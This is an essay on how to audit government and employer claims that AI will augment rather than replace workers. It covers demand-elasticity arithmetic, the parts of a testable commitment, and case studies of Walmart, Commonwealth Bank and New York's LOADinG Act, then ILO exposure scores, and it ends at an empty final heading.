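# Who should audit official claims that AI will augment rather than replace workers

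## What the claim says and what would test it

Economists call it augmentation when AI helps a worker do a job, and substitution or automation when AI does parts of the job in the worker's place. Many governments and employers say that AI will mostly augment workers. A government that believes this claim will spend on training and on spreading AI through the economy, while one that doubts it has more reason to prepare for large job losses. People who make the claim rarely say what evidence would disprove it.

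In July 2025, the White House said bluntly in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Keith Sonderling, then Deputy Secretary of Labor, was more guarded that November. He wrote in the US Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025) that the greatest challenge for the workforce "will likely not be job loss, but rather the speed of the change itself". In December, Australia's ministers said in the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) that "AI should enable workers' talents, not replace them". In June 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the government "wants AI to enhance people's jobs, not threaten them".

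Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade and industry minister, expects AI to drive growth but warned in August 2026 that this growth may not create jobs as past growth did (Liang, 2026, *AI will drive Singapore's economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*).

### Tasks, headcounts and the whole economy

A task is one piece of work within a job. An officer who processes benefit claims, for example, reads the form, checks the evidence, drafts a letter and telephones the claimant. If an AI system suggests wording but she still writes the letter, that is augmentation. If the system writes and sends the letter without her, that is substitution. If her office then asks her to check a sample of the system's letters for errors, that is task creation, because nobody did that work before. If her office cuts her hours, dismisses her or leaves a colleague's post empty because of the system, that is displacement.

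According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by a committee that advises the US government, generative AI can substitute for workers, augment them and create new tasks all at once. To show how much task creation has mattered, the committee reports that more than 60% of the job specialties in which Americans worked in 2018 did not exist in 1940. It also reports that technology displaced workers and created new openings at about the same rate from the end of the Second World War through the 1970s, but that since the 1980s it has displaced them faster.

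Whether work counts as augmented or substituted depends on how finely it is divided into tasks. Suppose the system writes the whole first draft of a letter and the officer corrects it. Someone who lists "write the letter" as a single task will record augmentation, while someone who lists "draft" and "correct" separately will record one substituted task and one that the officer still does. A claim about tasks therefore means little until its author specifies the list of tasks.

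Even with a fixed list, the claim can be true at one level and false at another. Testing it at the task level requires records of adoption, meaning how workers actually use AI. An exposure score cannot provide this evidence because it estimates only how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, January 2026) describes a clear case of augmentation, in which a primary school teacher plans lessons with AI, saves the equivalent of 30 days a year, and spends that time with his pupils and his own children.

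The employer's headcount is a separate matter. Ten such teachers would together save 300 days a year, which is more than one full-time post. Their school could use those days for the children, or it could choose not to replace the next teacher who retires, leaving nine who would each still be working with AI's help.

The claim can hold nationally while it fails for particular employers, because a person who loses a job at one firm may find a better one at another. National figures can also point in different directions. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, against an expected gain of 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A minister could cite the unemployment rate as good news even as critics cited the job losses, but neither figure alone shows AI's effect. Unemployment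 can fall because people find work or because they stop looking for it, and the National Academies committee expects ageing populations, low birth rates and probably tighter immigration to make workers scarce in most rich countries regardless of AI. In those conditions, AI could displace many workers without a visible rise in unemployment.

An auditor needs to know what employment would have been without the AI, especially where nobody loses a job. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect on the American labour market may be appearing as slower hiring. An employer can hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, and those who miss out do not know that they would have been hired.

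### How augmentation can shrink a workforce

It is tempting to think that if AI augments every task and substitutes for none, jobs are safe. Simple arithmetic shows otherwise.

In a hypothetical team of 100 people who make a product, AI helps with all of their tasks. Each person still does everything they did before, but now produces 25% more. If labour is the employer's only cost, wages stay the same, and the employer passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 20%, because each unit takes 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the labour it used to take.

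What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, which economists write as *e*. It measures how strongly buyers respond to price: with an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 0.5%, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it raises them by about 1.5%. If *e* is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^*e*. Each worker produces 1.25 times as much, so the employer divides by 1.25 to find how many workers it needs:

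Employment = 100 × 1.25^*e* ÷ 1.25 = 100 × 1.25^(*e*−1)

| Price elasticity of demand (*e*) | Units sold (100 before AI) | Workers needed (100 before AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (buyers ignore the price) | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 112 |

All four rows have the same technology and the same way of working with it, and differ only in their customers. An employer who says that AI will augment its staff without changing their number is therefore making a prediction about demand, whether or not it realises this.

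These assumptions favor the workers. If the employer passes on only half of the saving and keeps the rest as profit, the price falls by 10%, and the team shrinks to about 94 even with an elasticity of 1.5. If the employer keeps the whole saving, or spends it on higher pay for those who stay, the price does not change, sales do not grow, and 80 people can do the work.

Labour is rarely the only cost, either. If wages are half the cost of each unit, and the other half is materials and rent that do not change, a 25% gain in productivity again lowers the price by only 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the team again falls to about 94. In that business, *e* has to reach about 2.1 before employment holds steady. The AI system also costs money, which leaves less of a saving to pass on.

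Workers may fare better than the assumptions imply. AI may improve the product, so that customers buy more of it at the same price, or it may let the team sell something new. A single firm can also face much more elastic demand than its industry, because a lower price draws customers from rivals. That firm may grow and truthfully report that AI has added jobs, while its rivals lose as many or more. Once the rivals have bought the same tools, the advantage disappears, and the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand across the whole market.

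Public offices mostly sell nothing, so the effect on their jobs depends on the budget and the caseload instead of the price. If a benefits office must process a fixed number of claims, a 25% productivity gain lets 80 people do the work of 100, as in the top row of the table. If the government instead fixes the budget and lets the office process as many claims as it can, all 100 people stay and process 125 claims for every 100 they processed before. A minister chooses between those two outcomes, which is one reason it is easier to hold someone to a promise about public employees than to a prediction about the private sector.

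### Forecasts, promises and descriptions

The wording of the official statements differs. The White House wrote "will", Sonderling "will likely", the Australian government "should", and Kendall said "wants". An auditor has to know whether a statement is a forecast, a promise or a description of the present, because different evidence would refute each.

An auditor tests a forecast by waiting until a stated date and comparing the outcome with the prediction, regardless of who caused the outcome. Sonderling gave no date. He also ranked job loss against the speed of change without naming a measure of either, and it is hard to think of a scale that could compare them. His word "likely" makes the claim harder to test. Events that a good forecaster gives a 75% chance still fail to happen one time in four, so one miss proves little unless the forecaster has given a probability, or a run of forecasts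 that an auditor can score together. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, said without hedging that AI will "add to, enhance and augment Australian jobs", but he also gave no date or measure.

Kendall's forecast in her January speech was more candid than most of the slogans because it included job losses: "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place." But "in their place" could mean one new job for each lost one, in the same town and at similar pay, or it could mean some new jobs somewhere eventually. Testing these two readings would require quite different data.

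To test a promise, we check whether the person who made it did what they promised. People can only promise what they control. Kendall's government controls its own departments and the conditions on its grants, but it has much less say over how many people a private bank employs. It could keep every promise it made and employment could still fall. Kendall's word "wants" commits the government to very little. So does the description by Britain's Chancellor, John Healey, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), of an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind".

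In July 2026 a Brisbane radio host pressed Australia's Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, on whether the number of federal public servants would change as the government adopted AI. "No, I don't anticipate that," Chalmers (2026) replied in *Interview with Steve Austin, Brisbane Mornings, ABC Radio*. His answer is worded as a forecast, but he belongs to the government that decides the number, so a listener could fairly take it as close to a promise. It is specific enough to check, because the government knows its headcount. But the headcount alone cannot show whether AI has replaced any workers. Chalmers expected numbers to hold partly because the public service has taken on new duties, such as the national disability insurance scheme and more veterans' claims. Suppose AI lets a department of 100 people manage with 90, and new duties require another 10. The count stays at 100, as it would if AI had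 saved no labour and the duties had not grown. His forecast would be right in both cases, but AI would have replaced workers only in the first.

A description of the present can be checked straight away. Australia's employment department (DEWR) published one, *The AI and employment in Australia report*, on 8 July 2026. The report found no evidence of broad upheaval from AI in the labour market. It also found that occupations more exposed to automation by generative AI had grown more slowly than others, and the department called its results "suggestive, not definitive". Its economists used the national labour force survey and an index of online job vacancies, so another analyst could repeat the work. That analyst should first ask whether these data would have revealed displacement had there been any, because finding no evidence of upheaval means much more if they would have.

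Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, raised that doubt about his own description. *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he told a party conference event in September that there was no evidence AI had caused an overall fall in UK employment, but that official figures might understate the effect. A technology company had told him that it was recruiting fewer people because it had automated some tasks. British payrolls had shrunk by 101,000 over the year to July, but a payroll count does not record causes, so it cannot show whether AI caused a particular loss.

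Some official statements are compatible with any outcome. In Fookes and Western's *Labour Market* (2026), a written question from a British MP and a minister's reply of 30 November, the minister said the government was monitoring AI's "potential to drive both job creation and displacement". He also pointed to an extra £23 million for an AI Economics Institute that will study such effects. The money may well produce useful evidence, but that evidence could not contradict the minister's statement, which allows for both outcomes.

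### What a testable commitment contains

A testable commitment is a promise precise enough that its author and a critic, looking at the same records, would have to agree on whether it had been kept. It has nine parts:

- **Who is covered.** Employees only, or also contractors, agency staff and people the employer would otherwise have hired.
- **The measure.** Posts, paid hours, wages or dismissals. An employer can keep every post and halve the hours.
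- **The baseline.** The date or period from which change counts. An employer that cuts staff just before the baseline starts from a flattering figure.
- **The size.** How large a change the promise allows.
- **The deadline.**
- **The counterfactual.** The comparison that stands in for a world without the AI.
- **Access to data.** Which records the auditor may see, and whether the employer may refuse.
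- **The result that breaks it.** This includes what happens when the evidence is close to the line.
- **The consequence.** What the author of the promise must then do or pay.

The Australian sentence, "AI should enable workers' talents, not replace them", contains none of these. A version for one group of public employees might read as follows, with illustrative dates and figures:

> From 1 January 2027, federal agencies will introduce AI tools in half of their claims offices, chosen by lot. The other offices will wait until at least 1 July 2029. In the last quarter of 2028, the offices with the tools will use at least 97% as many paid hours of claims work as the offices without them, counting employees and contractors together and allowing for any difference between the two groups in the last quarter of 2026. The agencies will give an outside auditor their payroll, vacancy and workload records,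 and the auditor will publish a verdict by 31 March 2029. If the auditor's best estimate is below 97%, the agencies have broken this commitment, and the remaining offices will not receive the tools until the agencies have restored the missing hours.

This version is longer and much less quotable, but it can be proved wrong. Suppose both groups of offices start at 100 units of paid hours. If the offices with the tools reach 104 by the end of 2028 and the others reach 110, the agencies have broken the commitment, because 104 is only 94.5% of 110. Counting only jobs would not reveal this, since hours grew everywhere and nobody lost a job. If a budget cut instead brings the offices with the tools down to 95 and the others to 94, the agencies have kept the commitment, although a plain headcount would wrongly suggest they had broken it.

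The comparison can mislead if offices with AI work faster and take over claims from offices without it. Hours would then fall in the comparison group, and the agencies would appear to have kept a commitment they had broken. The auditor needs the workload records to catch this. A government can choose by lot which of its own offices get AI, but few private employers will do so, and nobody can do it with a whole economy. Without such a draw, an auditor has to find firms or workers similar to those with AI and argue that they are similar enough.

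The rewritten version also tests only the "not replace them" half of the original. Testing "enable workers' talents" would need a separate measure, such as pay or the range of tasks that officers handle. The National Academies committee describes helpful AI in similar terms, as systems that let people use their expertise on a broader variety of valuable tasks.

### Collecting data, reaching a verdict, imposing a consequence

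In an audit, someone other than a claim's author checks the claim against evidence and publishes a verdict. Someone has to collect the data, someone has to decide whether the claim is true, and, if the claim is a promise, someone has to impose the consequence of breaking it. One institution could do all three, but few do, for good reasons.

A statistical agency, a public body that collects data to publish totals and averages, is usually best placed to gather evidence. Firms answer its questions partly because the law normally bars it from revealing what any one of them reported, but that also prevents it from announcing that a named company broke a promise. Much of the most current evidence is outside government. The National Academies committee noted that companies such as LinkedIn, Indeed, Workday and ADP hold detailed, current workforce data that public agencies would struggle to collect.

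Reaching a verdict requires a different kind of independence. Australia's employment department had its own chief economist's office write the July report. The office deserves credit for its candour, but an outsider cannot tell whether a much worse finding would have appeared in the same form. The American arrangement is more awkward. Sonderling, who forecast in 2025 that job loss would probably not be the main challenge, became Secretary of Labor after a Senate vote on 30 September 2026 (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*, 2026). He now runs the department that planned an AI Workforce Research Hub to help track job creation and displacement. He therefore oversees people whose work could refute his forecast, though this is no evidence that he would interfere with their findings.

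The auditor usually has to leave consequences to a court, a regulator, a legislature, or a funder that can demand its money back. A forecast or description that turns out to be wrong needs only a public correction. If breaking a promise carries no formal penalty, an adverse verdict can still embarrass whoever made it, and that may be enough for a minister or a well-known company.

### Five questions for each case

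The bodies and records that might serve in an audit differ greatly in what they can do. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. **What can it see?** It may have data on tasks, on single employers or on the whole economy, and it may or may not see the posts that employers never filled.
2. **Can it compel answers?** When participation is voluntary, employers with something to hide can stay away.
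3. **Can it estimate a counterfactual?** This usually takes records of the same firms or workers over time, together with a credible comparison group that did not use AI.
4. **How quickly does it work?** A careful answer that arrives four years later may settle an argument among economists and be of no use to the workers concerned.
5. **Can it publish an unwelcome result?** That depends on who appoints its head, who pays for it, and whether the author of the claim can delay or edit what it releases.

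## Promises by employers that are specific enough to check

An employer decides how many people it hires, so it can promise more about its own workforce than a minister can about a whole economy. In 2025 the retailer Walmart gave a number and a time period for its workforce expectations, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave a figure to justify cutting jobs. New York State went further and barred its agencies by law from displacing their staff with AI. Only the bank's claim has been seriously challenged so far, and the bank withdrew it within weeks.

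### Walmart's forecast of a flat headcount

Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, said in September 2025 that over the next three years "we expect headcount to remain flat as roles evolve" (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Doug McMillon, then chief executive, warned that some jobs and tasks would be eliminated and others created. PYMNTS's *Walmart CEO Foresees AI Transforming ‘Literally Every Job’* reports that Donna Morris, the company's chief people officer, put the headcount at about 2.1 million worldwide and expected the mix of jobs to change significantly. John Furner, who then ran the US business and has since succeeded McMillon, had been vaguer earlier that month. He thought the US workforce of about 1.6 million would be roughly the same size in two, three or five years, according to Wahba's *Why Walmart’s U.S. CEO says staffing levels will remain steady*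 (2025).

The September statement has a measure (headcount), a baseline (about 2.1 million) and a deadline (September 2028). But Walmart did not say how much the number could change and still count as flat, and its published figures are too coarse to show whether headcount has stayed flat. Walmart's web page *Opportunity* puts the workforce at about 2.1 million at the end of January 2025, and its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for 31 January 2026. If the company rounds to the nearest 100,000, the workforce could have fallen from just under 2.15 million to just over 2.05 million, a loss of almost 100,000 jobs or more than 4%, without changing the published figure.

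As of late 2026, Walmart's annual reports contain only one count made after the forecast, taken about four months into the three-year period. That count fits the forecast, but a count taken so early was very unlikely to contradict it. The January 2028 count will come about eight months before the period ends, and the January 2029 count about four months after.

An employer that expects sales to grow and headcount to stay flat is also forecasting fewer workers for each dollar of sales. Walmart's revenue was $648 billion in the year to January 2024 (Walmart, 2024), $681 billion a year later (Walmart, 2025), and $713 billion in the year to January 2026. It had about 2.1 million staff each year, so revenue per worker rose from about $309,000 to $340,000 in two years. Had staff grown in step with revenue, Walmart would employ about 210,000 more people. It would be wrong to call these jobs lost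 to AI, because higher prices also raise revenue, and Walmart's fast-growing advertising business can bring in money without many more shop workers. Most of the rise in revenue per worker also came before the forecast.

Changes in hours are harder to see. According to the annual report, 92% of US staff are paid hourly and 68% work full time, but the report's workforce section doesn't give total hours. Suppose headcount stays at 1.6 million while the full-time share falls from 68% to 60%. If full-time staff average 38 hours a week and part-time staff 24, average weekly hours fall from 33.5 to 32.4. The lost hours equal the work of about 53,000 people at the original average.

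The same section has no count of people who left or joined. If 10,000 checkout workers quit and Walmart hired 10,000 drivers and technicians elsewhere instead of replacing them, its total headcount would stay flat even if none of the checkout workers could do the new jobs. Walmart probably has the data to show whether this is happening, because its leaders told reporters they monitor which types of job are shrinking, growing or holding steady.

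Some shareholders tried to get more of this information published. United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers, asked Walmart for a report on how it would measure AI's effects on its workforce, using metrics such as job quality, pay and training. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, published a supporting case that pointed to Walmart's restructured technology teams. The board called the report unnecessary and said Walmart already disclosed relevant information, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the proposal won about 4.95% of the votes, according to a preliminary count from Walmart (2026). Days later, PYMNTS's *Walmart Tries to Assuage AI Worries as Tech-Related Layoffs Rise* (2026) described a gathering at headquarters where Walmart told thousands of employees that AI would enhance their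 jobs, not eliminate them.

Walmart faces no consequences if its headcount forecast turns out to be wrong. Its annual report has a standard legal caution about forward-looking statements, which also covers management's public announcements and workforce strategy. The caution lists "expect" among the words that mark such statements, and Walmart accepts no duty to update them unless the law requires it. Lawyers write these cautions for investors, but this one also means that a critic who finds a large fall in headcount in 2029 will have shown that Walmart made a bad forecast, not that it broke a promise.

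### Commonwealth Bank and the voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It tied 45 of them to a new AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. A bank spokesman made a familiar claim about augmentation to Cyber Daily, saying that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on complex ones that "need empathy and experience", and that "some roles and work can change".

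The bank gave an unusually concrete reason for the cuts. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reported that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But union members who answered the phones said calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were taking calls themselves, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

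The testimony came from people whose jobs were at stake, and the union did not have the bank's call records. But overtime and rosters are recorded, so the bank could easily have refuted a false account. The testimony was also relevant to whether the bank still needed the 45 workers, because an employer that pays overtime and puts supervisors on the phones does not obviously have surplus staff.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bot, and demand then grew to 54,000. If the bot dealt with 2,000 of those, staff would answer 52,000. The bank could truthfully say that the bot had removed 2,000 calls a week, even though staff were answering more than before. The bank's figure would compare staff's calls with the number they would have had without the bot, but the need for staff depends on how many calls remain.

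A drop of 2,000 calls a week also seems a weak reason to remove 45 full-time roles, even if the bank expected the bot to take more calls later. Spread over 45 people, it is about 44 calls each, or one every 51 minutes in a 38-hour week, though some of that time goes on breaks, training and paperwork.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. Call volumes mattered because, under the Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job.

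The bank reversed its decision in August, before the Commission had ruled. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the 45 jobs were no longer needed. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* quotes the bank as saying that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all" the relevant matters. Staff could stay, move to another role or take a voluntary exit. The Market Online reported that calls had in fact increased. The Commission gave the union somewhere to take the dispute and made the bank defend its numbers, but it did not publish a finding on what the bot had done.

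This claim came under scrutiny largely because the affected workers were in a position to challenge it. The bank had named the jobs it was cutting and given a reason. The people in those jobs heard of the cuts before they had left, could watch the phone queue, and had a union that could afford a dispute. If the bank had instead stopped hiring and let 45 people leave over two years, it would not have had to give a reason.

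### New York's ban on displacing public employees

The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, is the closest thing here to a binding promise. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. As first passed, it prohibited any use of an automated system that led to the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of a state employee. A cut in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours counted as partial displacement. Agencies also could not transfer to a system employees' existing duties or "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees".

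The legislature rewrote the Act before the ban took effect. Hochul signed the first amendment on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back, a technology policy newsletter. The text from the New York State Senate (2025) keeps the ban on displacing workers and transferring their existing duties, and moves it into the state's Civil Service Law. It drops the clause on future duties and rules that required agencies to assess the impact of their systems and keep a human in charge of important decisions. The revised ban took effect on 1 July 2025 and expires on 1 July 2028.

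Later changes extended the protection to local government and school staff. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members of the public employees' union CSEA, gives the start date as 19 December 2025. A further amendment from the New York State Senate (2026) settled the wording for counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities.

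The statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty. In practice the unions will have to enforce it. *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that most disputes will go to the Public Employment Relations Board, which rules on the state's public-sector labour disputes, or through the grievance procedures in union contracts. The institute searched published decisions and found no dispute under the Act, but such cases often stay private for a year or more before a ruling.

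A dispute in Nassau County suggests what a case might look like. In September 2025 CSEA complained to the Board that the district attorney's office had reduced its members' overtime by automating the entry of case data. The union relied on bargaining law and its contract, because the Act did not yet cover counties. The Act would cover Nassau now, but its clause on lost hours excludes overtime, so the union would have to argue that the office had transferred existing duties to an AI system.

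It would also have to show that the software was an AI system as the Act defines it. The definition covers only systems that may "directly impact the public", for example by influencing who receives a benefit, and excludes basic automation. It clearly covers a system that decides claims, but probably not one that sorts an agency's own invoices, even if that system does the work of ten clerks.

It is less clear whether the Act protects vacant posts. The ban on transferring duties applies to work "currently performed by employees". If one of 20 officers who process the same type of claim retires, the other 19 still do that work, so the agency probably cannot give the retired officer's share to an AI system. If the only person who did a certain job retires, nobody currently performs it, and the ban may no longer apply. The deleted clause would have closed this gap by covering work that employees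 ordinarily perform. The Manhattan Institute reads the present wording more strictly and argues that it leaves agencies little room to automate as people leave. No court or agency has interpreted the wording.

Even on the strict reading, an agency could use augmentation to reduce its staff. If AI lets 80 officers process the claims that used to take 100, the agency can leave the next 20 vacancies unfilled. No officer loses a job or any hours, and people still perform every duty. A union could argue that the agency lost 20 positions because of AI, but the agency could answer that it chose not to hire, which the Act does not expressly forbid.

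State auditors have examined AI in New York's agencies, but not whether the agencies obey the ban on displacing workers. In April 2025 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of the Office for the Aging and the departments responsible for prisons, motor vehicles and transport (Bay News 9, 2025). It covered how the agencies governed their AI and called for more guidance, training and oversight, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The ban took effect three months later, so the auditors could not have checked compliance. A separate follow-up audit of New York City found that the city had not finished its rules for approving AI tools and for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. That audit followed up on governance recommendations from 2023, none of which concerned jobs.

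An auditor checking for displacement would first need to know which agencies use AI. The state's first inventory, published in December 2025, is a poor guide. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any systems, 19 in all. The list left out purely internal tools, and the state's technology office had not validated the entries. These gaps matter for jobs as well as transparency because the ban and the inventory share a definition of AI. An agency that decides its software does not belong in the inventory can argue that the ban does not cover that software either.

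The comptroller seems the obvious choice to do better. New Yorkers elect him separately from the governor, his auditors already examine agencies' records, and his office runs the state payroll. He could compare hours and vacancies in offices that adopted AI with those in similar offices that did not. A bill before the state senate would help by requiring public employers to give unions at least twelve months' notice of plans to acquire AI, with an analysis of the effects on staff. Auditors could then record hours and duties before the system arrives. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10025* (2026).

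### How the three measure up

The table scores each case on the nine parts of a testable commitment. For the bank, it scores the claim that the bot had made 45 roles unnecessary.

| Part | Walmart | Commonwealth Bank | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Partly: its own staff, with no mention of contractors | Yes: 45 roles | Yes: state and most local public employees |
| Measure | Yes: headcount | Yes: calls per week | Yes: jobs, pay, non-overtime hours and duties |
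| Baseline | Partly: a rounded total | No public figure | Partly: "existing" duties, with no list |
| Size | No: "flat" has no range | Yes: 2,000 fewer calls | Yes: no displacement allowed |
| Deadline | Yes: September 2028 | Not needed for a claim about the present | Yes: in force until July 2028 |
| Counterfactual | No | No | No: AI must be the cause, but there is no method for showing it |
| Access to data | No: only the annual total | No: the union said the bank refused | Partly: an incomplete inventory |
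| Result that breaks it | No | Implied: the bank still needs the staff | Yes: any displacement or transfer of existing duties |
| Consequence | No | None in advance, but the bank reversed the cuts | None in the statute |

New York's law is the most complete, but it was the bank's claim that publicly failed. Precise wording helps only if someone has a reason to use it and can get the evidence. The Finance Sector Union had members who worked on the phones and could take the dispute to a tribunal, and it got a result in about a month. Walmart's critics had a shareholders' meeting where they could raise their concerns.

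The Nassau complaint shows that collective agreements, the contracts between employers and unions, can give workers this kind of standing even where no statute mentions AI. They have two weaknesses as a way of auditing. Unions act mainly for people who already have jobs, so an employer that quietly stops hiring may face little resistance. The parties can also settle before anyone publishes a finding, which suits them both but leaves people at other workplaces with little to learn from.

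### The case against binding promises, and conditional ones

Employers have good reasons to avoid promises about jobs. Walmart's annual report lists tariffs, inflation, recessionary pressures and labour costs among the factors that could make its expectations wrong, and a retailer that had guaranteed its headcount would have to keep paying people through a slump. Publishing detailed records of hours by type of job could also show competitors how far a company had automated its warehouses.

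The Manhattan Institute also argues that AI is most valuable to government when it takes over routine work such as intake, drafting and review, and that New York forbids agencies to transfer that work even if nobody loses any pay. This is a strong objection to the clause on duties but a much weaker one to the clause on jobs, hours and pay. That clause by itself would let an agency automate the drafting of letters as long as it found the officers other work.

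Making a promise conditional on sales addresses most of the worry about demand. A retailer could promise to keep its paid hours in the United States at or above 97% of their 2025 level for three years if it sells at least as many goods as in 2025. For every 1% that sales volume falls below the 2025 level, the floor would drop by one percentage point. If sales fell by 8%, the floor would be 89%, so a retailer with hours at 91% would have kept its promise and one at 85% would have broken it. Nobody would need to prove that AI had caused the cuts, because the promise covers every cause except lower sales.

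To protect confidentiality, an outside accountant could inspect the sales and payroll records and publish only the floor and whether the company had met it. Choosing the condition takes more care. "Unless business needs change" would excuse almost anything, since the employer decides what its business needs. Sales volume is a better condition because an outsider can measure it and a company has little reason to lower it.

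Competition from rivals that automate faster is a harder problem. If they cut their prices, the retailer that made the promise may lose customers. Its floor on staff hours then falls with its sales, so it can reduce hours without breaking the promise, and its staff lose work because of AI in another company's shops.

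## Occupation scores used to predict augmentation

Walmart and Commonwealth Bank made claims about their own staff, but a minister who says that AI will augment a whole country's workers needs evidence about hundreds of occupations. That evidence often comes from exposure scores. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) published a set in 2023 and revised it in 2025. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government body that studies workforce needs, published its own study in 2025. Researchers at both organizations concluded that generative AI is more likely to assist or change most jobs than to take them over.

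### How a job gets its label

The method goes back to *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge which work tasks AI models like GPT-4 could speed up. The ILO's version starts with a list of tasks for each of 436 occupations. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, each task gets a rating from 0 (generative AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can do all of it). The researchers then calculate each occupation's average rating and standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the average.

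A high average task score with a small spread means AI could do nearly everything in the job, which points to automation. A lower average with a wide spread means AI could do some of the tasks but not others. Researchers take this as a sign of augmentation, because the worker would still be needed for the rest.

The benefits officer from earlier can serve as an example, with invented ratings for five tasks. Suppose a researcher subtracts the spread of the ratings from their average and labels the job "automation" if the result is at least 0.5 and "augmentation" if it is lower.

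| Task | Rating now | Rating once AI handles calls better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft the letter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Read the form | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Check the evidence | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Decide the claim | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Telephone the claimant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average minus spread | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The officer's job counts as augmentation with the ratings in the first column. If the researcher lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, the job counts as automation, although nothing about the officer, her office or the AI has changed. The label changes for a better reason in the second column, where AI has improved at one task and the job counts as automation even with the original cut-off.

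The augmentation label in the first column depends heavily on the officer's telephone work. The researcher has inferred only that she would still have tasks to do; nobody has observed AI helping her do better work. The calculation also gives every task equal weight, whether it takes her ten minutes or two days a week.

Short task lists make the labels more sensitive to individual ratings. Berg (2024), in *Generative AI and jobs*, a set of slides on the ILO's 2023 work, counted 163 tasks in the official descriptions of 29 clerical occupations. That is fewer than six per occupation on average, so a single rating typically makes up more than a sixth of an occupation's mean score.

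### What the ILO changed in 2025

In *Generative AI and jobs* (2023), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond used GPT-4 to rate the tasks for the first edition. They predicted that generative AI's "overwhelming effect" would be to augment occupations.

Two years later, models could work with images, audio and video, and developers were connecting them to other software. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) wanted to reflect these changes and to use more detailed task lists and more human judgement. They used Poland's national classification of occupations, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks, about ten times as many as the international one. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about tasks from their own broad occupational group and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, about 18 per task. Experts then reviewed a large sample of these ratings and adjusted some. An AI model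 then used the results to predict scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for those in the international classification.

This clearly improves on asking GPT-4 alone, but the survey covered only about one in ten of the Polish tasks. The other scores are a model's predictions of how people would have answered.

The new edition puts exposed occupations into four bands, or "gradients". One in four workers worldwide has a job with some exposure, but only 3.3% of workers are in the top band, where AI could do most of the tasks. In high-income countries the top band includes 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men, largely because clerical jobs still score highest. Some professional and technical jobs done mostly on computers also score higher than in 2023. Officials can quote "one in four" to raise alarm or "3.3%" to reassure.

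Gmyrek and colleagues also changed their conclusion in the 2025 edition, which calls "transformation" the most likely effect and describes it as a mixture of partial automation and people working with machines. A transformed job can therefore include a good deal of substitution, so the 2025 edition is weaker support than the 2023 edition for a promise that AI will augment workers rather than replace them.

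A single global score also hides differences between countries. In a later ILO paper, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks than assumed in the scores, even in occupations ranked as highly exposed.

The ILO's openness is worth copying. Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* has an online chart where anyone can look up an occupation's band and how its tasks scored. This lets critics dispute a particular rating, which Commonwealth Bank's staff could not do with the bank's call figures.

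### How agencies and ministers cite the results

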